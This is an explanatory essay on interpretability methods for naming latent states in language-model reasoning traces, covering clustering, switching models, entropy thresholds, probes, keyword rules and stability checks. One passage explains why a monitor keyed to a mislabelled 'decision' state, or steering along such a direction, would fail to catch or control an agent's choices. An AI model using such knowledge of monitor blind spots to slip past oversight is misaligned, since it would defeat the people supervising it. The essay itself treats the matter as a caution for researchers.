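# Naming the latent states of AI models: when a cluster may be called "decision" or "exploration"

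## What a name for a latent state claims

Researchers use a stated procedure to assign one of a small number of values, called latent states, to an AI model's internal activity at each step of its work. They often name these states with everyday words about minds, such as "decision", "exploration" or "verification". The procedure does not supply the names, so a name can be wrong even when the procedure is sound.

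### From activations to states

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before it. Training sets the weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes its activations, but nobody decides in advance what a given activation should represent. Many recent models also write text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer or act. Even at a single layer, a trace of ordinary length comes with millions of activations, too many for anyone to read.

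Sorting the steps of a trace into a few states makes the material manageable. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent, meaning a model that acts in an environment, built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. On each turn in a small grid world, the agent received a nine-by-nine text map showing walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. It then wrote a reasoning trace and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers split the traces into 153,622 sentences and averaged the layer 15 activations over each sentence's tokens, which gave 2,880 numbers per sentence. They compressed a sample of these lists and ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of groups so that each point is close to its group's centre. They set the number of groups to twelve and labelled them C0 to C11.

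A partition assigns every sentence to a group. A researcher can make one by clustering, setting a threshold on a measured quantity, training a probe (a classifier that reads a chosen variable from activations), or writing rules by hand. Each method produces a table that pairs every sentence with its group.

The grid-world table contains no reference to decisions. K-means received only activations, with no information about what a sentence meant or which move the agent made afterwards, so naming the clusters requires evidence from outside the table. Okcu and colleagues looked for such evidence by comparing their clusters with independent labels of each sentence's function. They found only a weak match and referred to the clusters by number in their quantitative analysis.

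### Four names for one cluster

Four possible names for the same cluster are "C10", "text weighing moves", "precedes a change of preferred move" and "decision". Only the first comes from Okcu and colleagues. The other three are invented here to show how much a name can commit its user to, and are not findings about the cluster.

"C10" is a cluster identifier. Someone who uses it asserts that the procedure put certain sentences in the same group. Little besides a clerical error could make that false, such as listing a sentence under C10 when its activations lie nearer another centre. A subtler mistake is to carry the number from one run to another. K-means numbers its groups arbitrarily, so a second run on the same data could return much the same group as C3, and a reader who compared the two C10s would be comparing different groups.

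The researcher's next label, "text weighing moves", is descriptive, meaning that it summarizes the text where the state occurs. The label is false if people who read a fair sample of C10 sentences, without knowing which cluster they came from, find mostly descriptions of walls and coordinates. If they find that sentences in the other eleven clusters weigh moves just as often, the label is true but useless. The label describes only the text. A model can write out the merits of going left and going up long after its preference has stopped changing, since a reasoning trace may not faithfully record the computation that leads to the answer.

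"Precedes a change of preferred move" is a predictive label. To measure preference, Okcu and colleagues fed the model its reasoning so far at many points along each trace, made it answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to each of the four moves. The preferred move at each point is the one with the highest probability. The label means that a change in this preference tends to follow a C10 sentence, in traces that weren't used to build the cluster or choose its name. It is false if changes follow C10 no more often than they follow other sentences at comparable positions in the trace. They found C10 unusually common at the sentences where the preference changed, but this doesn't show whether C10 comes before, with or just after the change. Even a well-supported predictive label does not imply causation.

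"Decision" is a functional name. Anyone who applies it to C10 claims that this kind of activity helps determine which move the agent makes. That claim is false if C10 only records a choice that another part of the computation has already made. It is also false if C10 accompanies the listing of options but the choice is made elsewhere, so that the agent would choose the same way without it. These two possibilities suggest the rival names "record of the choice" and "listing of options", which fit the same text and may fit the same predictions.

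A claim at one of the four grades can be true even if a claim at a lower grade is false. For example, a state might settle the agent's move while the sentences written at that moment are about the position of the key. The name "decision" would then be correct, even though the description "text weighing moves" would not fit. So a good descriptive label does not count as partial evidence for a functional name, because the two involve different claims.

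### Two accounts of function

What a functional name asserts depends on what a function is, and philosophers have two main answers.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that we can explain a system's complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts, organised in a certain way. A part's function is what it contributes to the system's capacity. *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* sets out his formal definition. Suppose a system S can ψ, and an analysis A aims to explain how. Relative to A, an item x has the function of φ-ing if x can φ within S and A succeeds as an explanation partly because it cites this ability. In the grid world, x is the state C10, S is the agent, ψ is choosing a move for the map in front of it, and φ is settling which candidate move goes forward.

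To apply the definition to a trained network, a researcher has to say which capacity the name belongs to, because the same state may contribute differently to choosing a move and to writing grammatical English. The researcher also has to explain the rest of the process: how the network reads the map, holds candidate moves and turns a settled choice into an output token. And the state has to be able to settle the choice in this network, under the conditions in which the agent runs. How the network came to be that way is irrelevant, so two networks with identical weights have identical functions in this sense.

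The other account, which goes back to the philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, defines function by history. On this view, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but selection preserved hearts for the pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* accepts most of Cummins's case but points out that his kind of analysis explains a system's present capacities and leaves aside why a part is present, and proposes adding a constraint on origins. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that selected functions can play a significant part in physiologists' explanations of how a body operates, even though these functions lack the relevant causal power themselves.

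Training is the nearest thing a network has to natural selection, since it adjusts the weights so that outputs with better scores become more likely. To call C10 a decision state in the historical sense, a researcher would need saved copies of the network from different stages of training, and evidence that activity of this kind improved the score and that training strengthened it for that reason. Its presence after training is not enough, because training can also leave behind patterns that never helped. The claim would also have to be about whatever weights produce activity in C10, because training acts on weights, while C10 is a region that k-means marked out after someone set the number of clusters to twelve.

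The historical account does have the advantage of giving malfunction a clear meaning. On that account, a state whose function is to settle the move can fail to do so, whereas on Cummins's definition a state that cannot settle the move lacks the function. Still, most people who name latent states have a finished network and no record of its training, and they want to know what the state does now. "Decision" is therefore best read in Cummins's sense, as the part the state plays in a capacity of the whole system. Anyone who means the stronger historical claim should make it separately.

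### Names that a program's code can settle

Researchers can sometimes replace numeric state names with functional ones without much trouble. In *A Behavioral State Vocabulary in Sony ERS-111 R-CODE*, Tucker (2026) studied the sample scripts that Sony distributed for an early model of its robot dog AIBO. He turned the scripts into 54 diagrams containing 292 occurrences of states under 47 titles. A few states at first had only numbers from the scripts. Tucker renamed State 200 "Quit Behavior", State 1011 "Reset Sample Count", State 1110 "Select First Average" and State 1200 "Reset Scan Counter".

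Tucker does not describe how he checked each new name, but a sceptic could check one by reading the instructions in the script. "Reset Sample Count" is right if the instructions under State 1011 set a counter of samples back to zero, and wrong if they do something unrelated. The code shows both what the state does and where control passes next, which is most of what Cummins's definition requires.

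A trained network has no such listing. Every weight can be inspected, but the weights are not divided into steps with one job each, and the analyst drew the boundaries of C10. The analyst therefore needs experiments to learn what a cluster does, whereas reading is enough for a script.

One of the AIBO script titles in Tucker's count is "Idle Thought". We can learn from the code which movements the robot makes in that state, but even with the code, it is hard to see what would make the state a thought.

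### Two older warnings

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) uses the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that programmers give to pieces of a program based on what those pieces are supposed to achieve. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL and BELIEVE as typical examples. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, using such names is one of three mistakes by AI researchers that the paper concentrates on. The name doesn't affect what the program can do, because the computer runs the same instructions whatever the label, but it may lead readers to believe a good deal more about the program.

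McDermott's remedy was to replace the suggestive name with a meaningless symbol, like those a Lisp system generates automatically, and see whether the program still looks impressive. *Truly Part of You* reproduces his example. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott says "looks much more dubious".

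Clustering gives each latent state a meaningless identifier, such as C10, before anyone names it, so a reader can easily test a paper by putting the identifier back wherever the name appears. "The agent enters its decision state and then moves" becomes "a sentence in C10 occurs and then the agent moves", which is a checkable claim about timing. If the paper's conclusion no longer follows without the word "decision", the argument depended on that word.

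MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) raised a version of this problem in psychology three decades before McDermott. They complained that their colleagues used "intervening variable" and "hypothetical construct" interchangeably. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relation among things one can measure. For example, giving a wire's electrical resistance means saying how much current a given voltage will produce. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, involves the further claim that something exists beyond the measurements.

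Their main example is "habit strength", from the learning theory of Clark Hull, who defined it by an equation:

habit strength = M (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it arrives, t′ the time between the stimulus and the response, and N the number of rewarded trials; the other letters are constants. Hull took the strength of an animal's response to be proportional to the result. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that multiplying out the brackets and regrouping the terms could define 15 alternative and equivalent sets of intervening variables. The data would support every set equally, because they fix only the overall relation between the four measured quantities and the response. As long as "habit strength" only names a grouping of terms, it adds no claim beyond the equation. Once it also means something in the animal's nervous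 system, it has what they call, following Hans Reichenbach, "surplus meaning", and the theory can be false even if the equation holds perfectly.

The same distinction applies to the names for C10. "Text weighing moves" and "precedes a change of preferred move" are shorthand for observable relations, and they are true if those relations hold. MacCorquodale and Meehl assumed that observed laws carry over to new cases, but for a predictive label this needs to be checked on fresh data. "Decision" has surplus meaning, so it could be false even if every observed relation held. "State" has almost no surplus meaning. MacCorquodale and Meehl set it aside as a wholly non-committal term that conveys only that the conditions are internal.

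MacCorquodale and Meehl still allowed hypothetical constructs. They thought that a rule admitting only terms reducible to observations was too strict, since physics could not satisfy it. "Decision" is a legitimate hypothesis about C10, provided that whoever uses the term presents it as a hypothesis and says how much of its ordinary meaning they intend. Okcu and colleagues do this for their own vocabulary, stating that they use "belief", "preference" and "commitment" as operational descriptions and not as evidence of human-like cognition.

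### When someone relies on a false name

A false name does the most harm when someone designs a system around it. Suppose an operator installs a monitor that pauses an agent for human review whenever the agent enters its "decision" state, to catch bad choices before it acts on them. If the state actually marks text that lists options, the monitor will interrupt the agent when nothing is at stake and miss choices the model makes without listing options. A monitor that waits for the text to state a choice may also trigger well after the model has settled on it. In the grid world, when the text contained an explicit commitment to a move, the model's preference had usually stabilised hundreds of tokens earlier.

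"Settled" is a risky name for similar reasons. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers stopped reasoning traces on arithmetic problems at various points and asked for the answer immediately. Models could often answer correctly at the very start, then did worse partway through, and became consistently correct only near the end. The paper therefore describes the early information as available to a diagnostic, and does not say that the model has settled on the answer. An operator who took the early success to mean "settled" might cut the reasoning short at any later point to save money, and could easily choose the point where the model's answers were worst.

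Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, depends even more heavily on a functional name, because it aims to change behaviour by changing the state. Okcu and colleagues tried it on the activations of the last few tokens of reasoning, from which they could predict fairly well how decided the agent was. When they added a direction associated with a particular move, the agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. They note that the information at that site may still play a causal part which their edits failed to reach. But an operator who had named that direction "decision" and relied on it to hold an agent back from a harmful action would have had no more control than a random direction would have given.

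## How the states were made and what each method settles

Anyone checking a state's name should first find out when it was assigned. With k-means clustering and switching models, researchers name the groups after the method has formed them. With thresholds, probes and keyword lists, the name is already part of the rule or the training labels, so it needs evidence that the rule or the labels measure the concept.

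### K-means clustering

K-means, which produced the grid-world clusters of Okcu and colleagues, looks for K centres, μ₁ to μ_K, and an assignment c(i) of each point xᵢ to one centre, that make the total squared distance small:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

K-means begins with K provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase J, the sum of squared distances between points and their assigned centres. But different starting centres can lead to different groups, so researchers usually try several starts and keep the run with the smallest J.

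Naming a cluster doesn't change J, so a low J is no evidence for the name. A low J only means that sentences in the same cluster have similar activations, which can happen because they share a topic, a length, a punctuation mark or a position in the trace. If activations vary more with a sentence's position than with whether it weighs options, k-means will mostly separate early sentences from late ones.

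Before the algorithm runs, the analyst chooses the unit of text, the layer, how to summarise each unit's activations and the number of groups. The number of groups needs its own stability checks. K-means returns K groups even when the points form one smooth cloud. Okcu and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, which forms groups only where points are dense and leaves out the rest as noise, in this case 77.1% of the points. That result depends on HDBSCAN's settings, but it is a reason to suspect that many boundaries between the twelve k-means clusters cut through continuous regions of points.

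Researchers can name clusters in a visibly separate step. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) clusters stretches of long interactions by their text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's content. The researchers listed each cluster's characteristic words only after fixing the clusters. They named one cluster of text from the model Phi-4 "Task clarification, context, and structured response", a descriptive label supported by characteristic words such as "clarify", "context" and "guidance".

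*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) had an easier naming problem because its prompts came from four known tasks, whereas sentences in a reasoning trace have no known labels. The researchers clustered the prompts without giving the algorithm the task labels, then used the labels to interpret the clusters. On all three models, every cluster held prompts from a single task, so "arithmetic" is a safe description of a cluster of arithmetic prompts.

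Without a key, researchers can easily choose a name that goes beyond the evidence. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) uses k-means to group tokens by how their entropy changes over time. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The three clusters have low, medium and high entropy, and the paper names them "Execution", "Logic" and "Thinking" after their frequent tokens. "Wait" falls under Logic and "wait" under Thinking. The paper's explanation is that the capitalised word opens a sentence in a fairly routine way, while the lowercase one interrupts a sentence spontaneously. That may be right, but it explains the split by the word's position in a sentence, which "Logic" doesn't describe. Naming the clusters "low", "medium" and "high entropy" would have kept to what the clustering established.

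### Switching models

K-means ignores the order of the sentences. A switching model uses it, on the assumption that an unobserved state persists for a while, changes now and then, and governs what the analyst observes. The basic version is the hidden Markov model. Mews, Koslik and Langrock (2024), in *How to build your latent Markov model*, define it by three components, for states numbered 1 to N:

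- Pr(S₁ = i) = δᵢ, the probability of starting in state i.
- Pr(Sₜ = j | Sₜ₋₁ = i) = γᵢⱼ, the probability of moving from state i to state j. These numbers form the transition matrix, and each of its rows sums to 1.
- f_j(xₜ), the distribution of the observation xₜ when the state is j.

Fitting the model finds the parameter values that make the observed sequence most probable, summed over every possible path through the states. The analyst can then compute the most likely path. A sentence's state depends partly on its neighbours, so two sentences with identical activations can be assigned different states.

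In a switching linear dynamical system, the state determines how activations change from one step to the next:

xₜ = A_j xₜ₋₁ + b_j + noise, when Sₜ = j

Each state has its own matrix A_j and offset b_j, so a state is a pattern of movement through activation space and need not occupy a particular region of it. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses this kind of model because the distribution of errors left by a single linear rule had several peaks, which suggests more than one regime. It rightly says only that switches between regimes "may represent" transitions between cognitive states. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) likewise starts from a numbered state that persists, governs how activations evolve and can be identified from them. A state could meet all three conditions without corresponding to anything we would call planning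 or checking.

As with k-means, names play no part in the fit, so more data of the same kind will never favour one name over another. The analyst's choices matter here too. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* takes the activation at each sentence's last token, whereas Okcu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, so the two procedures would extract different data from the same trace. Mews and colleagues say that this type of model needs equal time steps or some other meaningful regular unit. If the unit is a sentence, a four-word sentence and a sixty-word sentence each count as one step, so a state that "lasts five steps" may cover very different amounts of computation.

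Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *NEX*, combine a switching model with a naming rule. They cut each reasoning trace into rows of 32 tokens and recorded which of the model's internal units, called neurons, were among the most active in each row. For row r they computed

sᵣ = (number of neurons active in row r and in no earlier row) / (number of tokens in row r)

After correcting for the fact that fewer new neurons remain as a trace goes on, they fitted two states to the series and named the one with the higher mean "exploration" and the other "exploitation". This naming rule is explicit and repeatable, but it assumes that a model is exploring when it recruits new neurons. A change of topic or notation might also recruit them. The name "exploration" is therefore a hypothesis about the state, whereas "high recruitment" would be true by construction.

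Chen and colleagues also fixed the probability of staying in the same state at 0.95 to discourage rapid switching. Before any data, this implies an average stay of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 rows, or about 640 tokens. A single row in the middle of exploitation counts as exploration only if its observation is over 361 times more probable under the exploration state, because the path has to switch twice, at odds of 19 to 1 against each time. A further step merges any segment shorter than two rows into its neighbour. Long, coherent phases are a reasonable assumption, but since these settings favour them, finding them is weak evidence that the model works in phases.

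### A threshold on one quantity

The simplest way to make two states is to measure something and draw a line. Output entropy is a common choice for reasoning traces. If p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v as the next token, the entropy at step t is

Hₜ = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. The analyst chooses a cut-off γ and assigns every token with Hₜ ≥ γ to the high-entropy state.

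How γ is set affects what "high entropy" means. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets it separately for each trace, for example so that the top 10% of tokens count as high. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to keep a training method working as the model grows more confident and its entropy falls. But if someone called those tokens "exploration", every trace would contain about 10% exploration, even one in which the model was never very uncertain. A fixed cut-off allows comparisons between traces, although the share of high-entropy tokens may then shrink during training.

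Even with a well-placed cut-off, entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not about what to do. If a model is certain to choose "up" but could begin its sentence in four equally likely ways, its entropy is 1.39, the same as if four moves were equally likely. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes the related objection that a model can keep its token entropy high by varying locally plausible words that all lead to invalid reasoning.

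The words at high-entropy positions don't settle what to call a state either. *HTPO* (2026) lists the tokens with the highest average entropy and finds "however" and "unless", but also "hence" and "therefore". It associates high-entropy tokens in general with exploration. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the top 1% of tokens by entropy are mostly items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" are among the tokens with the lowest probability. The two papers sort tokens differently, so their lists needn't match, but a name that depends on how tokens are sorted isn't yet secure.

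Entropy can also be low when the reasoning is shifting or exploring. *ARES* (2025) notes that "but" and "however" can appear at very low entropy while marking an important shift. It therefore averages entropy over a short window of tokens, which identified reasoning-critical tokens better than single-token entropy did, though windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.43 between entropy and their neuron-recruitment measure. In 34.7% of rows, one measure was high and the other low. After reading such rows, they judged that recruitment tracked exploration more accurately, because in some low-entropy rows the model was generating hypotheses in an orderly way.

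A simple precaution is to use separate words for the measurement and the concept, so that a reader can accept the measurement and still question the interpretation. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) does this for an agent that answers the same question in several independent runs. It uses "activation similarity" for the average similarity of the hidden states (activations) across runs, and reserves "representational commitment" for what that similarity is meant to indicate.

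### Probes and control tasks

A probe learns its rule from examples. The analyst collects activations h, labels each one, say "verification" or "not verification", and trains a classifier. A linear probe computes

p(label | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The analyst chooses the layer and the type of classifier, but the choice that matters most for naming is who or what supplied the labels. If a script labelled every sentence containing "check" as verification, a probe with 99% accuracy has learned to predict the script's output.

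*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses correctness labels to define its groups, although it describes its method as hidden-state clustering. It summarises each reasoning trace by the change in its hidden states from start to finish, then averages 10,000 traces with correct answers to make a "success" centre and 10,000 with incorrect answers to make a "failure" centre. A new trace takes the name of the nearer centre. This step resembles k-means, but the names were set before any grouping. The names are unusually good because a deterministic checker can establish whether an answer to a maths problem is correct, whereas no such checker exists for "exploration".

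*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes another weakness of accuracy. A flexible enough probe may learn the task itself, using activations that only identify the word. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For comparison, they built a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

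Two probes had nearly the same accuracy on real tags but differed widely in selectivity, which is accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar, because the network did almost as well on random tags. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

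Later papers disputed how much a control task can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than meaning. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model by prompting it scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the contradiction to control tasks' assumption that random labels must be absent from the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to convey the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure gives a worse score to a probe that needs a lot of effort to learn the labels, and it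 doesn't require the tuning that control tasks do.

In reasoning traces, the main shortcut is usually position, since a probe for "decision" could score well just by detecting late sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a trace will recover the answer when the researchers copy it into another run, which happens more often with states from early positions. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they use some information besides position. The average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for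 Qwen 2.5 7B, measured in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

If states tend to persist across neighbouring sentences, shuffling individual labels destroys that pattern and makes the control task unlike the real one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which preserves the pattern within each sequence. When the task was to track whether a count was odd or even, the control probes stayed near 50% while the real ones scored at least 99.97%.

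Controls like these can show that activations carry information about the labels, but testing whether the model uses that information requires interventions. Controls also cannot correct a bad label. If annotators marked every sentence with a question mark as "exploration", a selective probe would be strong evidence that activations encode question marks, but not that they encode exploration.

### Keyword lists

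A hand rule makes the concept's definition fully visible, so a reader can check it without running anything. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, define three "cognitive states" by lists of words and short phrases:

- **Reflection** has 13 entries, including "wait", "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again".
- **Exploration** has 12, including "but", "however", "otherwise", "alternatively" and "different approach".
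- **Certainty** has 14, including "first", "second", "then", "next", "so", "therefore" and "conclude".

Half of the Certainty entries are words of order: "first", "second", "third", "then", "next", "after" and "finally". People use them to arrange steps, however sure or unsure they are of each step. Ordinary sentences, invented here, show how easily the lists go wrong if one applies them to text:

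- "But 7 × 8 is 56, and that settles it" counts as Exploration.
- "However we stack the blocks, the total is 12" also counts as Exploration, although "however" here means "no matter how".
- "First, I have no idea where to begin" counts as Certainty.
- "Then again, the question may mean something else" counts as Certainty.

Jiang and colleagues don't apply the lists to text, however. They apply them to hidden states, by way of the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model itself uses to turn its final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For the hidden state hₜ at token t, the procedure is:

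1. Compute the scores zₜ = W_U hₜ.
2. For each list c, take the highest score of any word on it: Aₜ(c) = max zₜ[w], over the words w in c.
3. Assign the state whose list has the largest Aₜ(c).

The label at a given token depends on which listed word the model scores highest as the next token. For example, the full stop after a confident sentence can be labelled Exploration because "But" is a likely way to start the next sentence.

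The procedure also has no "none of these" outcome. Suppose a model has written "9 + 8 =" and its scores are 22 for "17", 3.1 for "so", 2.9 for "but" and 1.0 for "wait". The procedure labels this state Certainty because "so" scores highest among the listed words, even though "so" is only about six billionths as probable as "17". At positions like this, the label depends on small differences between words the model is very unlikely to write.

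The lists also differ in ways that could affect the results. A logit belongs to a single token, but 7 of the 12 Exploration entries and 6 of the 13 Reflection entries are phrases, such as "on the other hand". The appendix describing the procedure gives no rule for scoring these phrases. All 14 Certainty entries are single words, many of them very common.

The labels in the paper's examples fit everyday usage better than they fit the lists. Jiang and colleagues label "First, we calculate the total outcomes as 63" as Exploration, though "first" is on the Certainty list. They label a sentence beginning "But does this satisfy the initial condition?" as Reflection, though "but" is on the Exploration list. These labels aren't necessarily errors, since the procedure works on scores and not on the written words, but they show that a reader can't tell from the lists what a state name will mean in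 practice.

The procedure may still detect a real difference. Exploration gave way to Reflection with probability 0.37 in traces with wrong answers, against 0.25 in traces with right answers, and Jiang and colleagues call this a "hesitation loop". Under the rule, this means the top-scoring listed word moved from the "but" list to the "wait" list more often when the answer was wrong. That difference could be useful for spotting errors. "Hesitation" is an interpretation that depends on the lists measuring the states they are named after. But *HTPO* classes "hence" and "therefore" with exploration because their entropy is high, while *Beyond Scalars* counts both words towards Certainty.

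### Six sentences under three procedures

The table below applies three procedures to six sentences from a grid-world agent. The sentences, entropies and clusters are all invented. The keyword rule, simplified here, looks for listed words in the text itself. The threshold rule labels a sentence "exploration" if its average entropy is at least 0.8. The clusters are identified only by letters.

| Sentence | Keyword rule | Average entropy | Cluster |
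|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "But the walls leave only one move, up." | Exploration | 0.3 (below) | B |
| 2. "First, is it shorter to go left or right?" | Certainty | 1.2 (exploration) | A |
| 3. "Maybe the key is reachable from below." | No match | 0.5 (below) | A |
| 4. "Alternatively, the agent could go down and around." | Exploration | 1.1 (exploration) | A |
| 5. "So the answer is up." | Certainty | 0.2 (below) | B |
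| 6. "Then there are the key, the door and the goal." | Certainty | 1.0 (exploration) | C |

A researcher who read the three sentences in cluster A might name it "exploration". All three procedures would then classify sentence 4 as exploration and sentence 5 as not exploration, but their results would differ for the other four. The keyword rule gets sentence 1 wrong because "but" introduces a conclusion, and sentence 2 wrong because "first" introduces an open question. The threshold misses sentence 3, a tentative idea in predictable words. It flags sentence 6, where the model could list the three objects in any order and the order doesn't matter. The clusters match ordinary usage best only because the example was built that way. With real activations, cluster A might just as easily have collected sentences about directions.

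The six sentences show that three papers could each report how often a model "explores" and disagree about most of the sentences without any calculation errors. Six sentences are too few to show which procedure is best.

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Typical naming error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Which steps have similar activations, given the layer, the summary and K | What the steps in a group have in common, and what the group does | Naming a cluster after its most striking sentences |
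| Switching model | Which stretches follow the same statistical pattern, and how often the pattern changes | What each pattern corresponds to | Treating persistence as a sign of a mental state |
| Threshold | Which steps exceed a chosen value of one quantity | Whether the quantity tracks the concept | Calling high entropy "exploration" |
| Probe | How well activations predict the labels | Whether the labels measure the concept, and whether the model uses the information | Taking high accuracy as proof that the label is right |
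| Keyword list | Which listed word occurs, or scores highest | Whether the word expresses the concept in its context | Reading a word's usual meaning into every use of it |

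## Checking that the states are stable enough to name

Suppose a researcher wants to call C10 "decision", but rerunning k-means with a new random seed scatters its sentences over four other clusters. The name then refers only to a result of one run, and any evidence about C10 applies only to that run. The software rarely warns of this. Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün (2026) point out in *CliPS* that many procedures for tidying up a fitted clustering model return a final partition however badly the model fits the data.

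### Refitting and matching

The easiest check is to rerun the procedure on the same steps with new seeds. Each run may number the same states differently, since there are K! ways to number K states (about 479 million for twelve), so the researcher first has to match the states between the two fits.

In this invented example, two fits each sort the same twelve sentences into three states. Each cell gives the number of sentences shared by one state from each fit.

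| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| State B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| State C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Matching each state with its closest partner can give two states the same partner. Here B is closest to 1, and C overlaps equally with 1 and 3, so both could be matched with 1. The assignment problem is to find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap. In this example, that pairing is A with 2, B with 1 and C with 3, with a total overlap of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 sentences. Swapping the partners of B and C gives only 7. With more states, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

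Nine out of twelve sounds good, but some agreement would arise by chance. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. It counts pairs of sentences, so it doesn't need the matching. Let nᵢⱼ be the entries in the table, aᵢ the row totals, bⱼ the column totals and n the number of sentences, and write C(m, 2) = m(m − 1)/2 for the number of pairs among m sentences. Then

S = Σᵢⱼ C(nᵢⱼ, 2), P = Σᵢ C(aᵢ, 2), Q = Σⱼ C(bⱼ, 2), E = PQ / C(n, 2)

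ARI = (S − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E)

Of the 66 pairs, the first fit puts 18 in the same state (P), the second puts 19 (Q), and both put the same 11 together (S). Chance would give E = 18 × 19/66 = 5.18 shared pairs on average, so the index is (11 − 5.18)/(18.5 − 5.18) = 0.44. Identical partitions score 1, and random partitions with the same state sizes score 0 on average.

Although the score is only 0.44, A and 2 contain exactly the same four sentences. All the disagreement is about which sentences belong to B and which to C. An overlap computed for each matched pair of states shows this. Dividing the number of sentences in both states by the number in either gives 1 for A, 3/6 = 0.5 for B and 2/5 = 0.4 for C. This check is especially important for rare states, because large states contribute most of the sentence pairs that the index counts. A state covering 2% of the sentences could break up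 completely and barely change the index, and a "decision" state might well be that rare.

Researchers can also compare the states' parameters. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues fit a Bayesian model, which yields many plausible draws of each cluster's parameters. They then cluster the draws. If the clusters are distinct, the draws form separate clumps, which move further apart as the sample grows, even when the data points overlap. Researchers using k-means could similarly cluster the centres from a few dozen runs with different seeds.

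### Changing the analyst's choices

Changing the random seed only tests whether the states depend on the starting point. They may also depend on the analyst's choice of the number of states, the layer, the pooling (how to summarise a sentence's activations) and the data, so the analyst should vary each of these while holding the others fixed.

The index still works when the two fits have different numbers of states, but a one-to-one matching then leaves some states unmatched. The researcher should check whether C10 remains, splits or merges into a neighbouring cluster when the number of clusters changes from twelve to eleven or thirteen. Adjacent layers usually carry similar information, so a state that appears at layer 15 but at neither 14 nor 16 is suspect. Disagreement between distant layers is less worrying, since a network may compute something in its late layers that it hadn't computed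 in its early ones. Switching from the average over a sentence's tokens to the last token alone can show that a state depends on punctuation.

The researcher fits a model to each half of the data, uses both models to label a third set of sentences, and compares the two labellings. It is best to divide whole episodes or problems between the halves, because neighbouring sentences from one trace resemble each other. Splitting by sentence would put near-copies in both halves and make the states look more stable than they are.

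### Why selection criteria favour too many states

People often leave the number of states to a formula. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log T

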